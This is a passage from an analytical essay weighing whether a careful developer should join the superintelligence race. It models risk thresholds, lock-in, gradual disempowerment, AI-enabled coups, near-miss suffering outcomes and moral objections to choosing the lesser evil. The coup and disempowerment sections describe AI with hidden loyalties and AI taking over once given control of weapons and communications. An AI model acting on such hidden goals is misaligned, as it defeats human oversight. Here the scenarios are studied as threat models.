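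More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government does not support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

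US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that it would create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI, and TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that developers could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements that prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile commentary, asks who would enforce that, since the Senate has no authority over other countries.

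Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, answers this objection in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and then keep anyone else from building it. They would begin with bilateral agreements, check compliance through the West's control over advanced chips, and deter countries that refused. He rejects Amodei's proposal to slow development because he thinks it would do nothing about the risk of extinction. That claim goes too far, since extra time could lower Q if researchers used it well.

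In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also criticised the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is to build it safely. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. But he did not say that Meta would stop or that governments should make it stop, and the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained about this. In the Trust situation, a statement like Wang's can help if it makes rivals expect more restraint. They are more likely to believe it if Meta also gives something up.

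### What happens if a ban fails

Inspectors can look for large data centres and track the chips in them. This will become less effective over time, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban the research that leads to those algorithms, but a few researchers with an idea are much harder to find than a data centre. The threat of force may also fail to deter anyone if states are unwilling to attack a nuclear power over its AI, and carrying out the threat could start a nuclear war.

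Tegmark argues that each country should adopt safety standards for its own sake, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. This is his answer to the usual objection that any country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't. Companies could keep selling AI tools that people can control, but anyone who wanted to build something more powerful would first have to show that the chance of losing control was extremely small. The United States and China could then jointly pressure everyone else. This plan works only if both governments think an uncontrolled AI would be worse for them than a rival's victory, so it needs a high C as much as a treaty does.

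A failed ban could also be worse than no ban, because careful developers would obey it and leave the work to people willing to break the law in secret. The next table compares taking part with staying out and campaigning for a ban. With an open future again valued at 0.95, it shows how likely the ban must be to hold for campaigning to be the better choice.

| | Risk if we take part | Risk if the ban fails | Chance of holding that the ban needs |
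|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Base case, but only careless developers continue | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| Project nearly always fatal | 90% | 95% | 6% |
| Project nearly always fatal, and certainly fatal if the ban fails | 90% | 100% | 11% |

Two people could therefore agree that a ban has a one-in-five chance of holding and still disagree about whether to campaign for it or take part. Someone who accepts the base case should take part, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should campaign, because they expect catastrophe even if they take part and so would lose very little if the ban failed.

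A company can also develop AI while calling for limits on everyone, as Anthropic does. This is better than doing either alone if the development does not weaken the campaign for limits. But it may well weaken it, because governments have less reason to believe in a danger if the people warning about it are also competing to create it.

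## The objection from lock-in and irreversible loss of control

The calculations so far assume that we decide only once, today, whether to take part. In practice, a company that stays out can often join later, while a company that has helped to start a dangerous project may be unable to stop it. If we expect to learn more soon, this difference is a reason to hold back even when taking part looks slightly better now.

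### The value of finding out first

Economists first worked this out for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. A government can preserve the area now and still develop it next year, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. Preserving the area is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of average benefits suggests. The OECD, which advises governments on policy, explains that this extra value is the value of the information we gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It disappears if we are already certain, if we can reverse the commitment, or if we would learn nothing by waiting.

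Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year by studying a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

The same mistake can occur in the base case. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that our rivals will certainly go ahead if we abstain and a 30 per cent chance that they certainly won't. Someone who uses only the average puts *a* at 70 per cent, above the 60 per cent threshold, and takes part immediately. Taking part now is worth 0.80, compared with 0.775 for never taking part.

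But suppose we can wait until we know what the rivals will do, and join only if they go ahead. We would have less influence by then, so the risk with us would be 22 per cent instead of 20. Waiting is worth

0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.831

This is 3.1 points better than taking part now. In 30 per cent of cases, nobody else would have started the project, so waiting lowers the risk by 15 points, or 4.5 points on average. In the other 70 per cent, joining late raises the risk by 2 points, or 1.4 points on average. Taking part now becomes the better choice if the risk after joining late exceeds about 26 per cent. At 30 per cent, joining late no longer lowers the risk, so waiting is no better than never taking part.

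The chance to wait also raises the threshold for taking part now. With a late-entry risk of 22 per cent, we should take part now only if the probability that others will go ahead is above 88 per cent, rather than 60 per cent.

Waiting is still worth 0.81 if our information about the rivals is right only 80 per cent of the time, whichever way they have decided. Its value falls below 0.80 if the information is right less than about 71 per cent of the time. Intelligence about a secret government programme might well be less reliable than that, but a company could hardly hide the construction of a huge data centre for long.

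The argument also depends on how we learn. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. We can learn some things about AI this way, such as whether a treaty is likely. But researchers may be able to discover how advanced systems fail only by building and testing them, so we cannot count on learning this if everyone waits. Anthropic uses a version of this argument when it says that safety research needs access to the most capable models.

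Joining early would be much less risky if we could reliably undo it. Suppose we could start now, find out that nobody else would have gone ahead, and then end the project with no lasting effect. Joining would then be worth 0.845, slightly more than waiting, because we would have an early start whenever the rivals were serious. A reliable exit is therefore worth 4.5 points in this example. Anthropic's old promise to pause offered something like this exit, but only for its own work. If the company's entry had already drawn others into the project, leaving would not have restored the open future.

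Waiting is not always right, even when a choice is irreversible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another. Waiting can also do harm that our example omits. Bostrom's timing model, for instance, counts the people who die before the launch. If waiting did more than 3.1 points of harm through deaths, lost benefits or background risk, we would do better to start now.

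### A remedy that is dangerous to stop

Solar geoengineering shows how starting something can commit people to continuing it. The most studied method would use aircraft to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles would cool the planet but leave the greenhouse gases in place. If a programme that was offsetting a lot of warming stopped suddenly, much of that warming would arrive quickly.

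*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) defines a termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after a geoengineering programme ends. It happens only if the programme was producing a lot of cooling, stopped suddenly and stayed off for a long time. About half the eventual warming would come within ten years, so if the programme had offset 1°C of warming, about half a degree would return in the first decade, on top of any warming from new emissions. That is roughly the fastest global warming that climate models project under very high emissions.

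People could avoid the shock by ending the programme gradually, but limiting the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for every degree of cooling. If one generation started a programme and let it grow to 2°C of cooling, its successors would need a century to end it safely.

Parker and Irvine nevertheless think that commentators exaggerate the danger. In the stratosphere, 92 per cent of the particles remain after a month and about half after eight months, and the oceans are slow to warm. If operators restarted the programme at full strength within a few months, temperatures would hardly change. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* warns of relatively rapid warming if a large programme does not restart within a year or two. An attack would cause such warming only if it destroyed hundreds of aircraft at many airfields and nobody replaced them.

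Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion to equip initially and $12.5 billion a year to run. Several countries could afford this, so if one stopped, another could continue. They conclude that backup equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries should protect a programme against all but the most extreme catastrophes. This is reassuring about terrorism and changes of government, but less so about a world war or an economic collapse, which could stop both the programme and its backup just when people were least able to cope with rapid warming.

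A small programme would be much easier to abandon. If the cooling stayed below about 0.4°C, even a sudden stop would cause no more than about 0.2°C of extra warming in the following decade. If the cooling grew by 0.2°C a decade, people would have about twenty years to study its effects before stopping became dangerous. This is a reasonable way to learn from an action without committing to it, provided that somebody is willing to stop when the twenty years are up. Parker and Irvine cite a stricter proposal by Tim Kruger that nobody should start geoengineering without an exit plan, which would be a very large capacity to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The cost of that capacity would count as part of the cost of geoengineering.

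### What the word "catastrophe" hides

Our scale gives every catastrophe a value of 0, even though people could recover from some catastrophes and not others. The usual definition of an existential risk, which Sotala and Gloor quote from Bostrom, covers both the end of intelligent life from Earth and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By that definition, a collapse that killed most people but allowed the survivors to rebuild would not be an existential risk.

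The threshold is somewhat lower if the AI systems in the base case might cause a collapse of this kind. Suppose that five percentage points of the risk on each path are the risk of a collapse from which humanity recovers, and that we value such a world at 0.5. The threshold then falls from 60 to 56 per cent. The change is small because both paths improve by the same amount.

Extinction leaves nobody to try again. A permanent loss of control to AI may leave people alive for a long time, perhaps even comfortable, but unable to change what happens to them. Permanent rule by a few people leaves humans in charge, though almost nobody has a say in how they rule. People living under either outcome might still prefer it to extinction, so we can't simply give both outcomes a value of 0.

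Until now no ruler has been able to make a regime permanent. Leaders die, their successors want different things, and officials forget or reinterpret what the founders intended. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would make it possible to overcome these obstacles. Computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in it. An institution could store a detailed account of its goals and use AI systems that share those goals to interpret and enforce them. If one copy began to change, the others could restore it. If no outside opponent were stronger, such an institution might pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years.

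Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this would be technologically feasible, not that it will happen. Their argument applies to good institutions as well as bad ones. A government could use the same technology to make rights permanent, though it would also make its mistakes about rights permanent. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky had called lock-in a weak point in his own case that this may be humanity's most important century. He described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no detailed technical report behind it. He could cite only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*. That work strengthens the case that lock-in is possible, but gives no basis for estimating how probable it is.

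### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI gradually, without any AI system rebelling. Most stories about losing control involve a sudden seizure of power. The paper starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumers, who earn much of their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending.

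If AI replaces most human work, both reasons become weaker. A union has no leverage over an employer that doesn't need its members. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or represented than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, so people lose political power as well as economic power.

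No one has to intend this result. A company that has people check every decision will lose customers to a faster one that trusts its AI. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. Young people have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, and employers have less reason to train them, which makes AI still more necessary. In the milder version, people remain wealthy but most economic activity serves purposes that nobody chose. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

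The loss of human skills resembles termination shock. A country that had let its doctors, engineers and administrators go might find it very dangerous to switch off its AI systems, even if it still had the legal and physical power to do so. Restoring those skills would take years of training, whereas a geoengineering programme has a buffer of months and a fleet that others could replace. The country would therefore need to keep enough trained people in reserve, even while paying them seemed wasteful.

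We do not know how much of this to expect. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, despite several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complicated ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. We cannot settle this main point of dispute from the historical record, because no earlier machine could compete with people across such a wide range of work.

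*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might instead cause a political revolt or a financial crisis that slows AI development and gives people another chance to change course. But a government can also use a crisis to take emergency powers, so we should not rely on one to correct the problem.

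A slow loss of control would give plenty of warning, but waiting to learn more would be risky because people's power to respond would shrink as the evidence accumulated. By the time everyone agreed that governments no longer needed their citizens, the citizens would have little left to bargain with. They would have to set limits, such as a minimum role for people in certain decisions, and enforce them before the harm was obvious.

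Gradual disempowerment also weakens the case for a careful developer. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Yet Q, the risk with us, is supposed to be lower than R, the rivals' risk, largely because a careful company would make better-behaved systems. If the danger comes from competing firms that use well-behaved systems, the careful company may reduce it very little. It could even increase the danger by selling systems that customers feel safe giving more authority.

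### Protecting against AI by trusting a few people

One response to a dangerous technology is to let very few people control it. Having fewer developers reduces the chance of an accident, the pressure to hurry and the amount an inspector has to watch. But those few people could use the technology to take power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove that obstacle. A head of state might insist on military AI that obeys him instead of the law. The leaders of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, and the government might then adopt it without knowing this. A small group could also keep the best systems for planning,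 hacking or weapons design to itself, and become much stronger than everyone else.

The report's remedies include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to powerful capabilities. Giving several parties access conflicts with the usual advice to limit who has dangerous capabilities. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving courts, legislators and outside inspectors enough access to check what it is doing, without giving everyone a copy of the model.

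Suppose that a single, tightly controlled project would reduce the risk in the base case from 20 to 12 per cent, but would add a 10 per cent chance that the people in charge make their rule permanent. That leaves a 78 per cent chance of success without permanent rule. If we value permanent rule at 0.3, the single project is worth 0.81, slightly more than the 0.80 from taking part alongside the rivals. If we value it at 0.1, the project is worth 0.79, and we should prefer to keep the competition. The two options are equal when permanent rule is worth 0.2.

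People who disagree about a single project may therefore have the same view of AI's dangers but different views of how the project's leaders would behave. The two dangers are also connected. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to give it control of weapons, police and communications while hiding the work from people who might have noticed that the AI was unsafe. If the AI's real goals differ from its owner's, it will be very well placed to take over.

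OpenAI prefers a market in which many companies can succeed to a race with one winner, and cites the danger of concentrated power as a reason. Competition makes permanent rule by a few people less likely, but in the account of gradual disempowerment it also drives companies to give up human control. Shared standards could reduce both dangers by letting several companies stay in business while stopping any of them from gaining an advantage by removing human oversight. These standards would need to cover how customers use AI as well as how developers build it.

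### Adding lock-in to the threshold

We can include these outcomes by taking some of the probability of success and giving it a lower value. In the base case, taking part has an 80 per cent chance of success. Suppose that 10 points of this are in fact a world where AI works but a few people rule permanently, which we value at 0.3. Taking part is then worth

0.70 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.73

If the rivals' path has no such danger, the threshold rises from 60 to 88 per cent. (The match with the figure in the waiting example is a coincidence.) But the rivals could also lock in their own rule. If their path carries the same 10 points of risk, it is worth 0.63 instead of 0.70, and the threshold is 69 per cent.

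More generally, let L be the chance of lock-in if we take part, M the chance if the rivals go ahead without us, and v the value of a locked-in world. The threshold becomes

a* = (N − (1 − Q) + L(1 − v)) / (N − (1 − R) + M(1 − v))

The formula assumes that the open future contains no lock-in beyond what already lowers N. The table shows the threshold for different values of the locked-in world.

| Chance of lock-in | World worth 0.3 | World worth 0, like extinction | World worth −1, worse than extinction |
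|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points with us, none without us | 88% | 100% | Never take part |
| 10 points either way | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| 10 points with us, 20 without us | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| None with us, 10 points without us | 47% | 43% | 33% |

In the first row, there is no case for taking part if the locked-in world is as bad as extinction, because we would reduce the ordinary risk of catastrophe by 10 points and add 10 points of something equally bad. The second row, which adds the same risk to both paths, is perhaps more realistic for two similar companies under the same government. The added risk still raises the threshold, because it makes the open future, which has no lock-in, look better by comparison.

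### Outcomes worse than extinction

A world can be worse than extinction if it contains enormous suffering that nobody can end. Such a world has a negative value on our scale. A value of −1 means that it is as far below extinction as success is above, and some people would choose a much lower number.

Even a small chance of a very bad outcome can then decide the question. Suppose that taking part creates a 1 per cent chance of a world worth −10, and that the rivals' path does not. This lowers expected value as much as 11 percentage points of extinction risk would, which is more than the 10 points we would gain by making the project safer. We should therefore abstain even if the rivals are certain to go ahead. If both paths could lead to this outcome, we would need to compare its probability on each, and the worse we assumed the outcome to be, the less the other numbers would matter.

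Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering, thinks we should give special attention to preventing futures full of it. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that to get an ideal future, the right people must build the first superintelligence, choose the right values, describe them correctly and avoid many technical mistakes. Preventing the worst futures may be easier, because many acceptable outcomes would avoid them. People who disagree about the ideal future can also agree that they don't want one full of suffering.

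Gloor worries especially about near misses, where careful developers almost succeed. For example, they might give an AI a goal that includes creating human-like beings and giving them good lives, but define a good life incorrectly. The AI could then create vast numbers of miserable beings. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with living beings would not have this reason to create them. But it might still create minds that suffer as workers, or simulate the evolution of life to study it, so he doesn't assume that an uncontrolled AI would cause no suffering.

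Near misses complicate the case for taking part. A careful company turns some complete failures into successes, but it may turn others into near misses. In the base case, where rivals are certain to go ahead, a 10 per cent chance of a near miss worth −1 would cancel the company's 10-point safety advantage. Nobody has good evidence about this probability. A company that counts only the chance of extinction would overlook the problem.

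Gloor therefore proposes fail-safe measures, which make the result less bad if control fails. One is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over when the AI fails certain safety tests. Another is to give experimental systems harmless goals that are still useful for measuring their intelligence, so that the result might be tolerable if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. He would also direct safety research towards the types of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering, and he warns that none of this work should speed up AI development.

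Suppose the chance of catastrophe if we take part is 20 per cent. If measures like these turned half of that into outcomes worth 0.4, taking part would be worth 0.84, and the threshold would fall from 60 to 44 per cent. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by four points would have the same effect. A company could pursue both approaches, but it would need to test whether a measure against one kind of failure made another more likely.

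These proposals are hard to apply to current AI. Developers don't write a model's goals into it, so they can't simply add a backup goal or be sure the model has learned a harmless one. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which develops Gloor's suggestion, acknowledges that such work was still mostly theoretical. Gloor also notes that fail-safe measures are easiest to introduce where researchers already take the risks seriously. This gives a careful company some reason to take part, but researchers who stay out can still develop such measures and publish them.

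### When staying out is also irreversible

People who want to take part can answer that abstaining may be just as hard to undo. If a rival builds superintelligence first and uses it to prevent anyone else from doing so, we will have no later chance to join. A government that dissolves its AI programme may also need years to rebuild it once the researchers have found other jobs. The OECD makes a related point about investment, that the damage from acting can be irreversible and the money spent to prevent it can be impossible to recover.

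This reply is correct, and it limits the argument for waiting. The waiting example assumed that we could always join after learning the rivals' decision. If we might then be too late to affect the project, waiting is worth less. With no lock-in, waiting is still better than taking part now unless the chance of being too late, given that the rivals go ahead, is above about 55 per cent. If the rivals' path also carries 10 percentage points of lock-in risk, with lock-in valued at 0.3, and our joining would prevent it, that threshold falls to about 30 per cent.

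Companies in an AI race may think the chance is higher than that. If AI is rapidly improving itself, a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. But the same speed would make them less likely to be able to correct a mistake after joining. A company that relies on this reply must therefore explain both why joining would help it control such a fast process and why staying out would let a rival control it.

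It must also show that the rival's lock-in is a good deal more likely or worse than its own. If the rivals are twice as likely to cause lock-in, at 20 points against our 10, the threshold falls only from 60 to 56 per cent. If we would cause none and the rivals 10 points, it falls to 47 per cent. Amodei's fear of authoritarian powers gives a serious reason to expect a difference, since a government that already suppresses opposition would probably use AI to do so permanently. But a company in a democracy still cannot put its own figure at zero, because its leaders or government may change after it has built the system.

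The company could reduce the need to guess by preparing to join without starting the project. It could train staff, study safety on existing models and arrange access to computing power. These steps would make late entry less dangerous. Rivals might mistake them for an attempt to race, so the company should let outsiders inspect its preparations and say publicly what would make it start the project.

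## The moral objection to choosing the lesser evil

So far we have assumed that taking part is right whenever it has the higher expected value. But many people think a company could estimate every probability correctly, find that its entry makes catastrophe less likely, and still be wrong to build the dangerous technology.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If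 George refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research faster.

In our calculation, *a* is 1, because somebody will certainly do the work, and Q is below R, because George would do the work with less enthusiasm. Taking the job is therefore better, even before we count the benefit to his family. Williams thought utilitarians would find this answer obvious, but he thought it was wrong.

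Williams objected to the way the utilitarian calculation treats other people's actions. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that only results make an action right or wrong. For a consequentialist, George is as responsible for the weapons his rival would develop as for any he develops himself, since he could have prevented them. Williams called this negative responsibility. Because the rival is zealous, George's opposition to chemical weapons becomes a reason for him to help make them.

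Williams considered this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and the convictions they have built their lives around. A utilitarian can include George's distress in the sum, but one man's unhappiness won't count for much. Williams replied that George's reluctance is more than an unpleasant feeling, because it expresses his belief that the work is wrong.

Consequentialists can answer that the people whom the weapons would kill have no reason to care about George's integrity. If his refusal leads to deadlier weapons, he has put his conscience ahead of their lives. Williams knew this charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness" and thought it only invited George to look at the matter as a utilitarian would. But we don't have to be utilitarians to think the victims have some claim on him, and under almost any plausible morality, people should set their commitments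 aside in a bad enough emergency.

In an example from Bernard Williams, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it, although he thought utilitarians reached this answer too easily.

We can compare these cases by asking how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Jim should refuse only if he thinks it is more than twenty times as bad. For a company whose rivals are certain to go ahead, the equivalent threshold is R divided by Q, which in the base case is 0.30 / 0.20, or 1.5. The company should stay out if it thinks a catastrophe it helped to cause would be more than 1.5 times as bad as one caused by others. If the rivals are only 80 per cent likely to go ahead, the expected loss from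 staying out is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.25, because the open future is worth 0.05 less than success. Dividing this by 0.20 lowers the threshold to 1.25. If the rivals are certain to go ahead and the company has a safety advantage of two percentage points, the threshold is 0.30 / 0.28, or 1.07.

Williams would have disliked this calculation, because he thought people should try to understand their moral convictions before weighing them. But it explains why someone can tell Jim to shoot and still tell a company to stay out. Few people would think the distinction between causing and allowing harm matters enough to let nineteen villagers die, but many more would probably think it matters enough to forgo a ten-point reduction in risk.

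Jim also knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, has no other way to save anyone, and can see the villagers begging him to accept. An AI company has none of these advantages. Williams admitted that examples like his, George's in particular, rule out other courses of action. In real life, George might find different work or campaign against the laboratory, and a company's founders have many more options than he does.

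The founders of AI companies are also much more visible than George. Williams dismissed the idea that George's choice would set a precedent, because hardly anyone would hear of it, but other people do copy these founders. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) recounts how DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals and distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. If each new company encourages another, a consequentialist has to include the later ones in Q.

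### Preparing for an emergency that we are causing

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks lesser-evil arguments often leave out who is responsible for the emergency. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, examines the case for research on solar geoengineering that the climate scientist Paul Crutzen revived in 2006. Crutzen thought cutting emissions was by far the best policy but had little hope that it would happen. Gardiner sets out the argument in nine steps:

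1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. Governments have made little progress on it in the past fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect this to change soon.
4. Without much faster cuts, people may eventually have to choose between catastrophic climate change and geoengineering, probably in fifty years or more.
5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
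7. So anyone who is forced to choose should choose geoengineering.
8. They will be able to choose it only if serious research starts soon.
9. So research should start now.

Steps 2 and 3 treat the failure to cut emissions as a fact about the world, like the path of an asteroid. But the people who would use the argument belong to the generation that is failing, and many of them live in the rich countries with the highest emissions. Gardiner thinks there is an important moral difference between preparing for an emergency and preparing for one that we will bring about through our own moral failure.

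Gardiner imagines a parent who lets a child climb into a pond and then stands by while the child is drowning, because the parent doesn't want muddy shoes and knows that an old man further away will jump in, at the risk of a heart attack. We would hardly think it enough if the parent had left a lifebelt near the old man. In the same way, he says, people who leave their descendants with a climate emergency owe them much more than research. They might owe a large compensation fund or a refugee programme, or they might have to try risky geoengineering on themselves so that later generations don't have to.

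Research might also make the emergency more likely, since governments that expect a technical remedy may put less effort into cutting emissions. Large projects also tend to create institutions whose staff want the projects completed. Gardiner reports these as serious worries but doesn't estimate the size of their effects. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 30 per cent. If research would halve the harm from an emergency, it is still worthwhile unless it raises that chance above 60 per cent. If it would reduce the harm by only a tenth, an increase to just over 33 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit.

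That part of his objection can be expressed as an expected value calculation, but his point about options does not need one. In his parody, climate chaos may one day force families to fight for food, and fighting is less bad than starving, so a family should take its children out of school now and train them for combat. Most of us would call this an evasion of responsibility, because better ways of preventing the chaos are still available. Even if geoengineering would be the right choice in an emergency, we would still have to decide how to divide our efforts before one arrives.

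Finally, Gardiner argues that people can be right to choose the lesser evil and still be morally compromised by it. His example is *Sophie's Choice*, William Styron's novel about a mother whom the Nazis force to choose which of her two children to save. She saves her son, never comes to terms with having given up her daughter, and eventually kills herself. Gardiner doesn't think she deserves blame in the ordinary sense, but he suggests that the choice may have marred her life as a whole. He calls this a marring evil. Choosing geoengineering might be one if it killed people whom climate change would have spared. In that case, anyone who forces the choice on a later generation commits an additional wrong.

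Many philosophers doubt that a justified choice can mar a life, and Gardiner says the idea is controversial. The idea also doesn't settle what Sophie should have done. If it is correct, a company that builds dangerous AI would still bear some responsibility for the harm even if it was right about the odds.

Defenders of geoengineering research reply that studying a technology is different from using it. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed that scientists continue research but agree not to test or deploy geoengineering in the meantime. Research would help scientists reject bad proposals, and the public would join the discussion once there were good ones to consider. Gardiner doubts such an agreement would hold, because any government could use the published results.

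Supporters of research can also reply that refusing to do it would punish the generation that faces the emergency, which will have done nothing to cause it. If we owe its members compensation as well as research, that is no reason to give them neither. I think this is a good reply to anyone who would use Gardiner's argument to ban research, but he concludes only that the argument for research is less decisive than its supporters believe. In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, Gardiner (2013) also rejects two versions of the claim that desperate nations would be justified in using geoengineering and that rich nations should help by researching it.

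For AI, much depends on what part a company played in bringing about the race it describes as inevitable. A company that tried to prevent the race and failed is in a position like the old man's. One that recruited investors by promising to win, or lobbied against limits that would apply to every company, is closer to the parent and has obligations beyond being careful.

### Who agreed to the gamble?

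Häggström objects that AI companies are risking everybody's lives without asking. He imagines a taxi driver who sees a bridge beginning to lift and asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Writing shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he points out that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, unlike the driver, had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

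In medicine, informed consent means that patients can refuse treatment. Häggström accepts that this doesn't work for a technology that affects everyone, because hardly any large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his 2026 response to Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence, Häggström says the minimum is consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

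Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we expose other people to danger all the time, for example by driving to work or giving someone the flu, so merely risking other people's deaths cannot settle the matter. He is right, and Häggström also accepts that some risks are too small to worry about. But the risk from driving is small for each person, most people benefit from being allowed to drive, and legislatures set the rules. A company that builds superintelligence would be taking a far larger risk under rules it had mostly written itself.

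Small risks also add up when many companies take them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, because other dangers threaten us if we don't build advanced AI. Häggström points out that this limit cannot apply separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving thirty-five of them.

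Aaronson's reason for accepting the risk is also a difficulty for Häggström, because no available option has everyone's consent. If a careful company stays out, people may face a greater danger from its rivals, and they haven't consented to that either. If every company stops, people remain exposed to diseases and other dangers that AI might have ended.

We don't usually treat acting and refraining alike. A surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave a patient alone. The exception is an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death, because there is no time to ask and nearly everyone would consent. An AI company might claim a similar exception, but AI companies have had years to ask. They also can't assume that nearly everyone would consent, since polling found that most Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is shown to be safe.

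When every option is dangerous, people's answers may depend on which options they are asked to compare. Suppose most people would like nobody to build superintelligence but, if somebody is going to, would rather have the careful company involved. They would sincerely say yes if the company asked whether to join its rivals, and no if it asked whether to start a project that nobody else would start. If *a* is 1, only the first question matters. If *a* is lower, the company's entry also takes away some chance that nobody builds superintelligence, and people who preferred that outcome haven't agreed to give up that chance.

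We therefore still have to argue about *a* even if we require consent, but requiring it changes who should decide what to do about *a*. A fair procedure would let people choose among all the real options, including an agreement to stop, and would tell them how uncertain the estimates are. No institution can now hold such a vote for the whole world. An international agreement approved by elected parliaments would come closest, though it would leave out people in dictatorships, children and everyone not yet born. A majority that voted to wait would also be deciding for old and ill people, who on Bostrom's figures have the most to gain from an early launch.

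Häggström is less impressed by the claim that somebody else will build it anyway. He thinks this partly explains why companies behave as they do but does not excuse them. I agree that the claim is not an excuse in itself, since anyone in a race can make it. But if a company really would reduce the danger by taking part, a well-informed majority might ask it to, much as the villagers beg Jim to accept.

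### Why expecting doom is not a licence

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against desperate measures, even though he wrote in "Death with Dignity", an April 2022 post, that humanity would almost certainly not survive superintelligence. He suggested that people should therefore try to improve the odds of survival, however poor, and regard even doubling a tiny chance as an achievement.

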